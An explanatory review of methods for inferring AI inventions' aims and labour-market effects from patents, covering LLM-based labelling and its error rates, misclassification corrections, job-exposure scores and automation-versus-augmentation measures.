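A large language model can label a document when given definitions, worked examples and the text, and it often returns a reason with the label. Pelaez and colleagues were among the first to do this with AI patents. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Pelaez and colleagues turned their rulebook into a prompt, added 14 examples with reasoning, and had the model label their 10,000 sentences. The model labelled a sentence about assessing the risk of collusion between service providers as "direct" and a remark that medical data need protection as "contextual". It gave no label to a complaint that neural networks are "black boxes". It also recognised themes missing from the examples, such as clean energy.

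On 1,000 sentences drawn at random from the 10,000, the researchers agreed with GPT-4's labels 95 percent of the time. This figure isn't comparable to their earlier 79 percent agreement with each other, which came from working separately before the rulebook existed. In the later check, they seem to have been approving or rejecting GPT-4's answers, and Pelaez and colleagues describe its written reasons as persuasive. The sentences also came from a set the team had deliberately filled with likely public-value statements, so the error rate on ordinary patent text could be quite different.

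Labelling the 10,000 sentences cost about $1,200, and labelling all 5.4 million would have cost about $650,000. Pelaez and colleagues therefore trained cheaper classifiers on 9,000 of the labelled sentences and tested them on the other 1,000. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only when both are high. The best classifier scored 0.85 with three labels and 0.91 when it only had to separate public-value statements from everything else. BERT for Patents scored only 0.78 with three labels, below the general-purpose models. They suspect it lacked some of the wider knowledge needed to recognise public values because it was trained only on patents.

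The sentence labels still have to be combined into a label for each patent. The documents averaged about 35 sentences. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in about half of the 35-sentence patents that contain no relevant statement. A rule that labels a patent based on a single flagged sentence would then be almost useless.

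Later work has shown that labels from language models often lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. Asking whether Chinese patents are more aimed at automation than American ones is a test of the same kind. Labels from the strongest models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and labels from small models about half the time. The errors more often hid a real difference than created a false one.

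Careful prompting didn't help much, since the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in risk. But someone who wanted a particular answer could try several models and prompts, and in 68 percent of the cases with a real difference, this was enough to produce a significant result in the opposite direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that changing models partway through a project can reverse a finding by accident, because different models err in different directions.

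### Letting several models vote

Some researchers use several models and take the majority answer. Ozcan, Ozgozler and Sakar (2026), in *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling*, had three models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b) vote on patents connected with local government. They retrieved 46,375 documents, about 89 percent of them Chinese, and kept the 30,964 that at least two models labeled relevant. The models then voted on whether each patent was radical or incremental, and whether it concerned a product, a process or a service. The same procedure could be used to label a patent's aim, though this study did not do so.

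The system labelled a patent radical only if that label received two votes, which happened for 5.65 percent of patents. It labelled the rest incremental by default, even when a model had returned an unreadable answer. It stores every vote, so an analyst can review the disputed cases. Ozcan and colleagues did not test the labels against expert coding, and they state that "label accuracy remains untested". Fewer than 1 percent of outputs were unusable, but that figure measures only whether the models answered in the right format.

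Taking a majority vote among models works well when their mistakes are independent, but adds nothing when they all make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. Under the same condition, if each model has a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the majority's rate is about 0.1 percent.

Language models are closer to the second case than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence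 follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Three models with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7.

On one of Kohli's datasets, the panel was right 78 percent of the time and the best single model 84 percent. When all nine models agreed on the main dataset, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Voting has also done worse than the best single model outside language puzzles. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models scored 84 percent on legal questions, against 91 percent for the best one. Votes may still help a team choose which documents to read by hand,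 but they are a poor substitute for reading a sample that includes the unanimous cases.

### Following citations from patents to papers

Researchers can label a paper by its later use. They find the patents that cite it, label those patents by their text or codes, and apply those labels to the paper. A paper that no patent cites gets no label, and recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

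Citations in patents are hard to find because patents list some on the front page and mention others in the body of the text, often in abbreviated or garbled form. Marx and Fuegi (2022), in *Reliance on science by inventors*, used hand-written rules and a machine-learning program to extract 16.8 million references to papers from the full text of US and European patents. Precision was 99.4 percent. Recall was 78 percent on 5,939 randomly sampled and cross-verified citations, and 88 percent on those written without mistakes.

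The share of patent citations to papers that appear in the body of the text has fallen from two thirds half a century ago to about one third today. These citations are less likely than front-page citations to be copied from other patents, and studies that use only the front page understate how much commercial invention draws on academic science. The dataset *Reliance on Science in Patenting* gives each link between a patent and a paper a confidence score from 1 to 10. It also records where the citation appears and whether the applicant or the examiner supplied it, so researchers can exclude examiners' citations.

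Because the program's precision is high, a patent it matches to a paper almost certainly refers to that paper. The citations it misses matter most for papers with few of them. If it misses each reference independently, it finds at least one for 78 percent of papers with a single citation in the body of a patent, and for 95 percent of those with two. Heavily cited papers are more likely to be linked to a wrongly labeled patent. If a surveillance classifier has a false-positive rate of 2 percent and a paper is cited by twenty patents unrelated to surveillance, there is a one in three chance that the classifier labels at least one of them as surveillance.

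### How errors distort a rare category

The earlier formula for the measured share used precision, which changes whenever the true share changes. For comparing years or countries it is easier to work with the false-positive rate, which is more likely to stay the same:

measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The second part counts the false positives, which outnumbered the correct labels in the earlier example of a rarer subject. With recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the results are:

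| True share | Measured share | Flagged documents that deserve the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 45% |
| 4% | 5.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 82% |
| 30% | 25.4% | 94% |

When the true share of documents with an aim is 2 percent, the labeller is right about 97.6 percent of all documents, yet more than half of those it flags don't have that aim. If the true share doubles to 4 percent, the measured share becomes only 1.4 times as large. The measured share is too high for rare aims and too low for common ones, so they look closer in size than they are.

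Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, (3.56 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) gives back 2 percent. The correction needs good estimates of recall and the false-positive rate for the same corpus and period, and for rare aims it is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were really 1 percent, the same measured share would imply a true share of 3.2 percent, more than four times the 0.7 percent implied by a rate of 3 percent.

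A team has to read about 3,000 documents that don't fit the label to estimate a false-positive rate of 2 percent to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. Measuring recall takes even more reading, because only about 100 documents in a random sample of 5,000 would fit the label.

It is usually cheaper to check the two piles of documents that the labeller produces. The team reads a random sample of the flagged documents to estimate precision, and a random sample of the rest to see how many were missed. Then

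true share = measured share × precision + (1 − measured share) × fraction of unflagged documents that deserve the label

If precision is 45 percent and the team finds nothing relevant among 500 unflagged documents, up to about 0.6 percent of unflagged documents could still be relevant, so the true share is between 1.6 and 2.2 percent. This range is much narrower than the one from the first correction and requires much less reading, although uncertainty about precision would widen it somewhat.

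Both corrections can fail if a team applies one set of error rates to every year or country. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random errors from systematic ones, which push labels in a particular direction, and warns that conclusions can be biased even when accuracy and agreement are high. Suppose researchers start calling any reliable program "safe", and a safety classifier's false-positive rate rises from 2 to 3 percent as a result. The measured share would then rise from 3.6 to 4.5 percent even though the amount of safety research had not changed. To detect this, a team needs a separate hand-checked sample for each period it compares.

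## Can patents show which jobs a technology is aimed at?

Patents describe what an invention does but rarely name the occupations whose work it might change. Economists therefore compare the text of patents with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that typically lists about twenty tasks for each of several hundred occupations. They call the closeness of the match a job's exposure to the technology.

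### Matching verbs and nouns

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, built the best-known version of this comparison from pairs of words. A program extracts each verb and the noun it acts on from the titles of patents in a given technology, so "Method for diagnosing a medical condition" gives "diagnose, condition". The program does the same for the tasks in O*NET, so a doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition gives "interpret, test" and "diagnose, condition". Webb groups related nouns under broader headings, so a title and a task can match without using exactly the same noun. For AI, he collected 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*.

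Each pair gets a score, which is its share of all the pairs found in the technology's patent titles. To score an occupation, Webb averages over its pairs, giving more weight to tasks that matter more in the job:

exposure = Σ (task weight × sum of the scores of its pairs) ÷ Σ (task weight × number of its pairs)

Suppose AI patent titles contain 10,000 pairs, of which 50 are "diagnose, condition" and 10 are "interpret, test". The pairs' scores are 0.5 and 0.1 percent, for a total of 0.6 percent for the diagnostic task. Suppose the doctor's only other task is explaining procedures to patients, which contains one pair and matches no AI patent. If the diagnostic task has a weight of two thirds and the other a weight of one third, the doctor's exposure is (2/3 × 0.6) ÷ (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1), or 0.24 percent. That number means little by itself, and Webb uses such scores to rank occupations.

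The scores are shares, so doubling the number of AI patents would not change them if the new patents had the same mix of subjects. The method therefore measures the direction of invention, not the total amount. Of the four readings of "aim", it comes closest to capability, because a patent title usually describes what a method does and seldom why anyone would want it.

Webb tested the method on software and industrial robots, two technologies that had been around long enough to affect jobs. He scored occupations against each technology's patents and tracked their employment and wages over the following decades. For both technologies, the highly exposed occupations lost employment and wages, even after he allowed for differences in industry, education and how easily the work could move abroad. Few exposure scores have passed a test like this, although something else may have hurt the same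 jobs at the same time. Other economists have since extended this kind of test to nearly two centuries of patents.

Webb found that AI patents, unlike those for software and robots, were directed at high-skilled tasks. He estimates that if AI replaces workers as the earlier technologies did, it will narrow the gap between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles but leave the top 1 percent unaffected. This forecast depends heavily on that assumption, because its size and direction are based on the effects of robots and software. Webb last revised the paper in January 2020, so its AI patents predate ChatGPT and most work on large language models.

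### Matching whole descriptions

Word pairs lose most of the context. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, point out that matching terms doesn't distinguish a data bank from a bank that lends money. Averaging the embeddings of single words ignores word order, so it treats "data entry and analysis" as much the same as "analysis of entry data". Septiandri and colleagues instead computed one embedding for each whole task description and one for each patent's title and abstract. They used 17,879 tasks from 759 occupations and 24,758 US patents from 2015 to 2022, which they selected from about 75,000 by keeping only those in WIPO's core AI categories.

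Their AI Impact measure is the share of an occupation's tasks that are impacted by AI. A task counts as impacted if its cosine similarity to the closest patent is above the 90th percentile for all tasks. Cardiovascular technologists rank highest, with 16 of 25 tasks impacted, followed by sound engineering technicians, nuclear medicine technologists and air traffic controllers. Pile driver operators and dredge operators rank lowest.

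Because the cut-off is the 90th percentile, a tenth of all tasks will count as impacted whatever the patents contain. A collection of patents for coffee machines would give the same share. The scores can therefore be used to rank occupations, but they can't be used to estimate how much work AI patents affect. Septiandri and colleagues chose the 90th percentile partly because the 95th would have left 55 percent of occupations with no impacted tasks.

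Some of the matches are also poor. The closest patent to a machine-tool operator's task of changing machine programs and entering new specifications covers recording network configuration changes on a blockchain. The match's similarity score is 0.837, almost the same as for a much more sensible match between transcribing medical dictation and a patent on generating clinical summaries. Two of the researchers judged the relevance of 100 matches, but their kappa of 0.84 measures only how closely they agreed with each other.

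Septiandri and colleagues repeated Webb's historical test with their own method on US census data from 1980 to 2010. They found that exposure to robots was associated with falls of 9 percent in employment and 4 percent in wages, and exposure to software with falls of 10 percent in employment and 7 percent in wages. They say these declines are smaller than Webb's and attribute the difference to spurious matches between patents and tasks in his data.

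The two rankings of exposure to AI often agree. Both put operators of medical imaging equipment and people who analyse data near the top, and jobs that depend on personal contact near the bottom. They disagree about manual work that follows no fixed routine, such as cooking, washing dishes and waiting at tables. Webb rates these jobs as highly exposed, while Septiandri and colleagues place them among the least affected and suspect that his matches for them are too coarse.

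Part of the disagreement may come from what each method counts. Webb's score rises with the number of patents that mention a pair, so a task that hundreds of inventors are working on scores higher than a task that interests only one. The AI Impact measure uses only the closest patent, so one good match counts as much as a thousand. Webb's approach therefore better shows where inventors are putting their effort, while the AI Impact measure better shows which tasks have at least one relevant invention.

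Neither ranking is very informative about recent AI. In the newer one, proofreaders and insurance underwriters are among the twenty least-impacted occupations, and Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that their patents don't capture large language models. The choice of patent office seems to matter less. When they added patents from China, Japan and South Korea, the new scores correlated at 0.93 with those based on US patents alone.

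Exposure scores that don't use patents give quite different results. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared Webb's patent-based score across 773 occupations with two popular alternatives. One uses crowd workers' ratings of how AI applications relate to human abilities, and the other uses people's and GPT-4's judgments of tasks. The two alternatives had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, but only 0.03 and −0.03 with Webb's score. Rai argues that both alternatives mostly capture how much thinking a job involves. Webb's score is only weakly related to that (0.13), which seems at odds with Webb's finding that AI is directed at high-skilled tasks, although skill and cognitive content are not the same thing. Rai adds that nobody has shown that the patent-based score measures exposure to AI either.

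Patents have the advantage of being a fixed record, while scores that depend on a language model's judgment can change with the model. In an experiment described in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, researchers gave different models the same instructions and task descriptions. The models' estimates of the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14 to 51 percent.

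### Identifying automation patents without matching them to jobs

Some researchers don't use job descriptions and only classify patents by whether they are about automation. Mann and Püttmann (2023), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, define an automation patent as one for a machine or program that carries out a process independently, needing people only to start and supervise it. Assembly robots and cash machines qualify, but so do a gaming machine and an information terminal for funeral homes, which may not replace any workers. Mann and Püttmann chose this definition so that it would not assume any particular effect on jobs.

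They labelled 560 randomly chosen patents by hand, had a second person review every label, and used the results to train a classifier called Naive Bayes. It looks for 623 word stems, of which "automat" is the most informative, and calculates

score for automation = P(automation) × P(stem 1 | automation) × P(stem 2 | automation) × …

where P(stem 1 | automation) is how often the first stem occurs in automation patents. It does the same for non-automation and picks the label with the higher score. The multiplication treats the stems as independent, which they aren't ("input" and "output" tend to turn up together), but the method often works well anyway. Mann and Püttmann excluded most chemical and pharmaceutical patents by rule, because these often use words like "automatic" in another sense.

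The classifier was applied to all 5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2014, and the share it labeled as automation patents rose from 23 percent in 1976 to 59 percent in 2014. An earlier draft, Mann and Püttmann (2017), reported a rise from 25 to 67 percent. On 199 test patents, the published version's classifier agreed with the human label 77 percent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 23 percent and a recall of 78 percent.

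Correcting for misclassification with these error rates gives a true share of about 65 percent in 2014, (59 − 23) ÷ (78 − 23), but zero in 1976. There were certainly some automation patents in 1976, so the false-positive rate for that year must have been lower than 23 percent. If it was 15 percent, with the same recall, the true share was about 13 percent. The share very probably rose a lot, but 199 test patents spread over four decades are too few to establish by how much. Part of the rise may have come from US courts and the patent office making software easier to patent during this period. Mann and Püttmann argue that advances in the technology itself over the same period were the main cause.

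Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, looked only for machinery that replaces workers in existing tasks. They labelled classification codes instead of individual patents. They reasoned that attorneys can describe the same machine with or without the word "automatic", so the wording of hundreds of patents under the same code is much stronger evidence than the wording of any one patent.

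Hémous and colleagues searched about 268,000 European machinery applications written in English for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor". They counted "automat" only if it appeared at least five times, or at least twice near words such as "machine" or "warehouse", to exclude things like automatic transmissions. For each patent classification code, or combination of codes, they calculated the share of patents with at least one of the terms. In the stricter version of the measure, a code counts as automation if this share is above 48 percent, the 95th percentile among detailed machinery codes. Any patent in the world with such a code then counts as an automation patent, including the many whose text the researchers didn't have. This means that a patent unlike others with the same code gets the wrong label. The method also covers only machinery, which is about 18 percent of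 all patents and excludes most software.

Hémous and colleagues label 9.4 percent of machinery patents as automation, while Mann and Püttmann's classifier labels 29.8 percent of the same patents. The classifier picks out 70 percent of the patents that Hémous and colleagues label, so the two methods agree on only about a fifth of the patents that at least one of them labels as automation. Patents on elevators and printing machines account for some of the gap. These machines run without human intervention, so they fit Mann and Püttmann's definition, but they don't necessarily take over work that people still do.

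The two measures also moved in opposite directions between 1985 and 1994, though both show a large increase by the 2010s. In the narrower measure, which covers inventions with applications in at least two countries, automation's share of machinery patents fell from 9.4 percent in 1985 to 7.5 percent in 1994, then rose to 19.1 percent in 2015.

### Do higher wages lead to more automation patents?

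Hémous and colleagues built their measure to test an idea dating back to Hicks that expensive labour leads to labour-saving inventions. The relevant wages are mostly those paid by the inventing firm's customers, because a company that makes packing robots sells them to companies that employ packers. For each of 3,236 inventing firms, they therefore averaged wages across 41 countries, giving more weight to countries where the firm had patented more before the study period. They then compared changes in these wages with the firm's patents two years later, between 1997 and 2011.

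A 1 percent rise in low-skill wages led to 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents, probably because automated machines need skilled people to program and maintain them. Wages had no effect on the same firms' other machinery patents. This is some evidence that the automation labels are meaningful, since labels assigned roughly at random would have shown the same effect in both groups.

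Policy changes also link higher labour costs to more automation patents. Higher minimum wages were associated with more of these patents. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms pushed more people into the labour market and lowered labour costs, especially for low-skilled workers. Afterwards, foreign firms that depended more on the German market produced fewer automation patents than those that depended on it less.

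This evidence doesn't cover AI outside machinery. If the same logic holds there, high salaries for programmers, lawyers or radiologists could be drawing AI research toward their work. In AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a press notice about the study, the researchers call for work on this question.

### Job losses in occupations, job gains in towns

Webb found that exposed occupations lost jobs, whereas Mann and Püttmann found that automation patents raised employment. To get from patents to jobs, Mann and Püttmann first had to work out which industries use each invention. They relied on a set of patents from the early 1990s for which Canadian examiners had recorded the likely industry of use, and applied the same pattern to US patents with similar codes. They then scored 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people live and work:

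local automation = Σ over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × sum over five years of ln(1 + new automation patents))

Patents may respond to the labour market as well as affect it. Mann and Püttmann therefore used patents from foreigners, universities and governments, who have less reason to react to American wages, to isolate the variation that local conditions did not cause. A one-unit increase in the score raised the share of adults in work by 0.36 percentage points over five years, about a quarter of the average five-year change. One unit is equivalent to an industry's yearly automation patents rising from 23 to 29 in a zone with an even mix of industries.

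The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, including 100 machinists. New machine tools eliminate 20 machinists' jobs, but the factory's costs fall, it sells more, and the town's shops and service firms hire 30 people. A study of occupations would record a 20 percent loss for machinists, while a study of towns would record 10 more people in work. The machinists who lost their jobs may not be the people hired for the new ones.

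Mann and Püttmann's detailed results fit this explanation fairly well. The entire gain in employment came from services, and they found no significant effect on manufacturing employment overall. Employment fell among makers of machinery and transport equipment, which use most of the robots. Zones with a larger share of routine manufacturing work gained less. Hémous and colleagues, who compared sectors, also associated automation with lower employment within manufacturing but found no significant effect across the whole economy.

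The definition of automation probably matters too. Webb's method counts a patent only to the extent that its title matches something workers already do. Mann and Püttmann also include inventions that create new products, such as the gaming machine. Businesses that adopt these may hire people without laying anyone off, so a broad definition should give a more favourable average effect even if both studies followed the same workers. Rerunning the commuting-zone analysis with the narrower labels from Hémous and colleagues would help show how much of the difference comes from the definition.

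Timing may also matter. The gains in total employment came mostly before the mid-1990s, and manufacturing losses became significant in the 2000s, so the favourable average may not hold for newer technology. Both studies also make relative comparisons, one between occupations and the other between places. If automation raised or lowered employment everywhere by the same amount, neither would detect it.

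### Exposed to what?

Webb's exposure score doesn't distinguish replacement from assistance, so his prediction that AI will narrow wage inequality depends on assuming that exposed workers will be replaced. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found growing agreement among exposure measures that high-wage jobs are the most exposed, but it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for the people in them. The measures mostly capture whether a technology could do a task, and leave out cost, law and whether employers will adopt it.

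A high score for truck driving could mean that a machine will replace the driver, help the driver or monitor the driver. Septiandri and colleagues count 45 percent of the tasks of industrial truck and tractor operators as impacted, and the patent they match most closely to the driving task is for unloading trucks autonomously. They also cite research on long-haul drivers, who have so far kept their jobs but now have devices that monitor their health.

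Exposure to existing tasks can't by itself show whether a technology would replace workers or help them. Suppose one program diagnoses a condition and sends the patient home, while another diagnoses it and offers the doctor a second opinion. Both yield the pair "diagnose, condition" and raise the doctor's exposure score by the same amount. Autor and colleagues have tried to separate the two kinds of technology by also comparing patents with a second set of job descriptions.

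## Can patents separate AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them?

Researchers have tried four ways to separate patents for AI that replaces workers from patents for AI that assists them. They have looked for patents that explicitly describe an invention as labour-saving, compared patents with both what a worker does and what the job produces, tracked changes in employment, and inferred the effect from the kind of task involved. All four methods depend on what counts as assisting a worker, which economists disagree about.

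### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types and consider only one of them unambiguously pro-worker:

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Unclear |
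| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Unclear |
| Automation | A robot that installs cables | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Unclear |

All five types raise output per hour. A better tool can still leave workers worse off, because their earnings also depend on the price of what they produce. Suppose an electrician does two small installations an hour at $40 each, and a new cable stripper raises that to four. If competition brings the price down to $25, the electrician's hourly earnings rise from $80 to $100, but at $15 they fall to $60.

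Expertise also has to be scarce to be well paid. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000 for a job that is in some ways the same. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training. Because scarcity affects pay, Acemoglu and colleagues hesitate over expertise-levelling tools. The oximeter, for example, lets a medical technician take a reading that once required one person to draw blood, another to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the specialists' skills become less scarce.

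Saving labour is also different from replacing expertise. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated some of the drudgery of writing, but resisted AI because it threatens to devalue their skill at crafting stories.

Most patent studies use "augmentation" broadly enough that it could cover every type in the table except automation. Acemoglu and colleagues use "labour-augmenting" only for tools that make workers better at tasks they already do. A study could therefore find that most AI patents are augmenting without showing that they are good for workers in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense.

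The economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody really knows what pro-worker AI is. He thinks an ordinary person would count labour-augmenting, expertise-levelling and new task-creating technologies as good for workers. He also sees a paradox in the definition, because expanding people's capabilities usually makes expertise more common, but expertise is usually valuable only when it is scarce. Education also levels expertise, since people who could read and write lost a large advantage when schools taught everyone else. Yet Gans doesn't recall anyone saying that universal education was bad for workers.

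The paradox disappears when a technology creates work that few people do yet, such as servicing spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases are unusual and the first people trained for the new work will later face competition. Gans's point about prediction is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues call an AI teaching aid pro-worker because it could let teachers do more sophisticated work. Gans replies that it might also let more people teach effectively, which would make it expertise-levelling.

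Whether a tool creates new tasks or levels expertise depends on who could do the work before and how many people take it up afterwards, and inventors have no reason to include either in a patent. At best, a patent can help separate technologies that perform a worker's tasks from technologies that improve what the worker produces. The approaches below all attempt some version of this simpler distinction.

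### Searching for promises to save labour

The most direct approach is to look for patents that explicitly describe their inventions as labour-saving. Fabio Montobbio and colleagues did this for robots, using US patent applications from 2009 to 2018. They found such patents at companies that use robots as well as companies that make them, and the work affected ranged from logistics to health care.

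An inventor who writes that a machine will reduce the number of workers presumably means it, so an explicit promise is good evidence of stated purpose. But a keyword search for these promises misses inventors who don't mention workers, so the count is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many patents replace workers.

This measure also provides very little information about assistance. Patents without a stated promise to save labour include those for tools that assist workers, tools that replace them, and tools unrelated to work. A researcher could search for phrases such as "assists the technician", but attorneys can use these phrases just as truthfully for tools that lower workers' pay, such as the hypothetical guide for untrained aircraft mechanics.

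The phrase "reduces labour" is ambiguous too. An electric cable stripper reduces the labour needed for each installation, but Acemoglu and colleagues class it as labour-augmenting because the electrician still does the work. Researchers would have to read the surrounding text to see whether the inventor expects the invention to help a worker go faster or to replace the worker.

### Comparing patents with tasks and job titles

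*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares patents with two descriptions of each occupation. It defines automation innovations as those that substitute for an occupation's labour inputs, and augmentation innovations as those that improve its outputs or make them more varied or useful.

The text for the inputs came from task descriptions in the 1939 and 1977 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US Department of Labor reference work. The text for the outputs came from the index that census staff consult when they classify people's answers about their jobs. It lists about 35,000 detailed titles, such as "Technician, fingernail", under a few hundred broader occupations. The idea is that a title mostly indicates what a worker produces, while a task description covers what the worker does.

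They treated the two sets of texts in the same way, so any difference in the results comes from the texts:

1. Reduce each patent and each occupation's description to its nouns and verbs.
2. Represent each word by an embedding.
3. Average the embeddings for each document, giving more weight to words with high TF-IDF scores.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between every patent issued in a decade and every occupation.
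5. Keep the most similar 15 percent of patent–occupation pairs and add up the patents linked to each occupation, giving more weight to those cited more often than others of the same age.

An occupation's exposure is then

exposure of occupation j = ln(Σ over patents i of c_i × L_ij)

where L_ij is 1 if the pair made the top 15 percent and 0 otherwise, and c_i is the patent's relative number of citations. Matching with task descriptions gives automation exposure, and matching with job titles gives augmentation exposure.

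The procedure classifies a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails as augmentation for the occupation that includes nail technicians. It classifies a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically as automation for mail handlers, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The coat may well reduce demand for dry cleaning, but it doesn't perform any of the cleaner's tasks, so it would not meet a stricter definition of automation.

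This procedure assumes that a match with job titles indicates assistance. It does not look for words about helping or replacing workers, so the evidence for that assumption has to come from what later happened to the occupations.

### What happened to the occupations

Autor and colleagues first looked at new job titles. Census staff add a title when enough people report it, as they did with "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. The researchers estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Occupations with 10 percent more augmentation exposure gained new titles about 2 percent faster over a decade. Automation exposure made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for augmentation.

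This result could have been circular, because the new titles are part of the text used to measure augmentation. Autor and colleagues found similar results when they removed the titles before matching the patents. New titles can also appear without any new technology. They appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to import competition from China, and faster in others as shifts in the population's age mix changed what people bought. A new title also doesn't necessarily mean valuable work. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Amazon's warehouse pickers as a distinctive new occupation whose skills are easy to acquire and whose pay is correspondingly low.

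Employment is a better test. Autor and colleagues compared employment growth across occupations within the same industry over 1940–1980 and 1980–2018. The table shows the ten-year change in employment associated with 10 percent more exposure.

| Method | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | +0.14% | −0.10% |
| Using earlier breakthroughs | +0.36% | −0.42% |

The direct comparison can't establish cause and effect. If people start spending more on health care, for example, hospitals hire more staff and inventors file more medical patents, so patents and employment could rise together even if the patents had no effect on employment. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the number of patents but should have no other connection to employment.

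The researchers used breakthrough patents as their instrument. The text of these patents is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. A breakthrough tends to produce a wave of related patents about two decades later. The researchers therefore predicted an occupation's later patenting from whether it had an above-median number of links to breakthroughs from 20 years earlier, controlling for its links to patents in general. They then used only the predicted patenting.

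This makes it much less likely that current demand for workers explains the results. The approach still assumes the old breakthroughs affected employment only through the later patents and not, for example, by changing what consumers wanted. The instrument is also weaker for 1940–1980. But the effects had the expected signs in manufacturing and in the rest of the economy, and few text-based measures are supported by evidence this good.

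Many occupations are highly exposed to both kinds of patent. The correlation between the two exposures is 0.74 for 1980–2018 and 0.63 for 1940–1980. An earlier version of the study, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2022), put them at 0.67 and 0.58. Some of the correlation is probably real, since growing demand for an occupation's services makes both kinds of invention more valuable. Some may be an artifact of the texts, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure may not separate the two kinds cleanly.

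In the earlier version, 60 percent of the augmentation links, which match patents to job titles, were also automation links, which match patents to occupations based on tasks. If the two sets of links were unrelated, the overlap would be about 15 percent. The contrast in employment therefore comes from the occupations where the two measures differ. Between 1980 and 2018, machinists and radiologic technologists were more exposed to automation than to augmentation, and industrial engineers were the reverse. Using the breakthrough estimates, an occupation with 10 percent more exposure to both would have lost only about 0.06 percent of its employment over a decade.

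### Why this can't give the share of patents that augment

The exposure scores can't show how much invention goes into each kind of technology, because keeping the top 15 percent fixes the number of links in advance. Septiandri and colleagues' cut-off fixed the share of impacted tasks in much the same way.

Suppose inventors obtain 1,000 patents in a decade and there are 100 occupations, which makes 100,000 possible patent-occupation pairs. The procedure always keeps 15,000 automation links and 15,000 augmentation links, even if every inventor switches to building machines that replace workers. The switch might change how similar a patent and an occupation must be to count as a link.

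Removing the pairs that have both kinds of link still leaves an even split, before any weighting by citations. If 60 percent of the augmentation links are also automation links, then 9,000 pairs have both, leaving 6,000 with only augmentation and 6,000 with only automation. An analyst who kept 10 percent of the automation pairs and 20 percent of the augmentation pairs would find twice as many augmentation links in the same patents.

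Because Autor and colleagues apply the 15 percent cut-off separately in each decade, a general shift of invention toward automation would leave the balance of links unchanged. Their finding about recent decades concerns how strongly employment responded to exposure, which could have changed even if the mix of inventions stayed the same. In the direct comparisons, the loss of employment that went with 10 percent more automation exposure grew from 0.03 percent per decade in 1940–1980, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.20 percent in 1980–2018. The gain from augmentation shrank from 0.21 to 0.08 percent. They warn that their measures "lack sufficient cardinality" for firm conclusions about these changes, meaning that the scores rank occupations better than they measure amounts.

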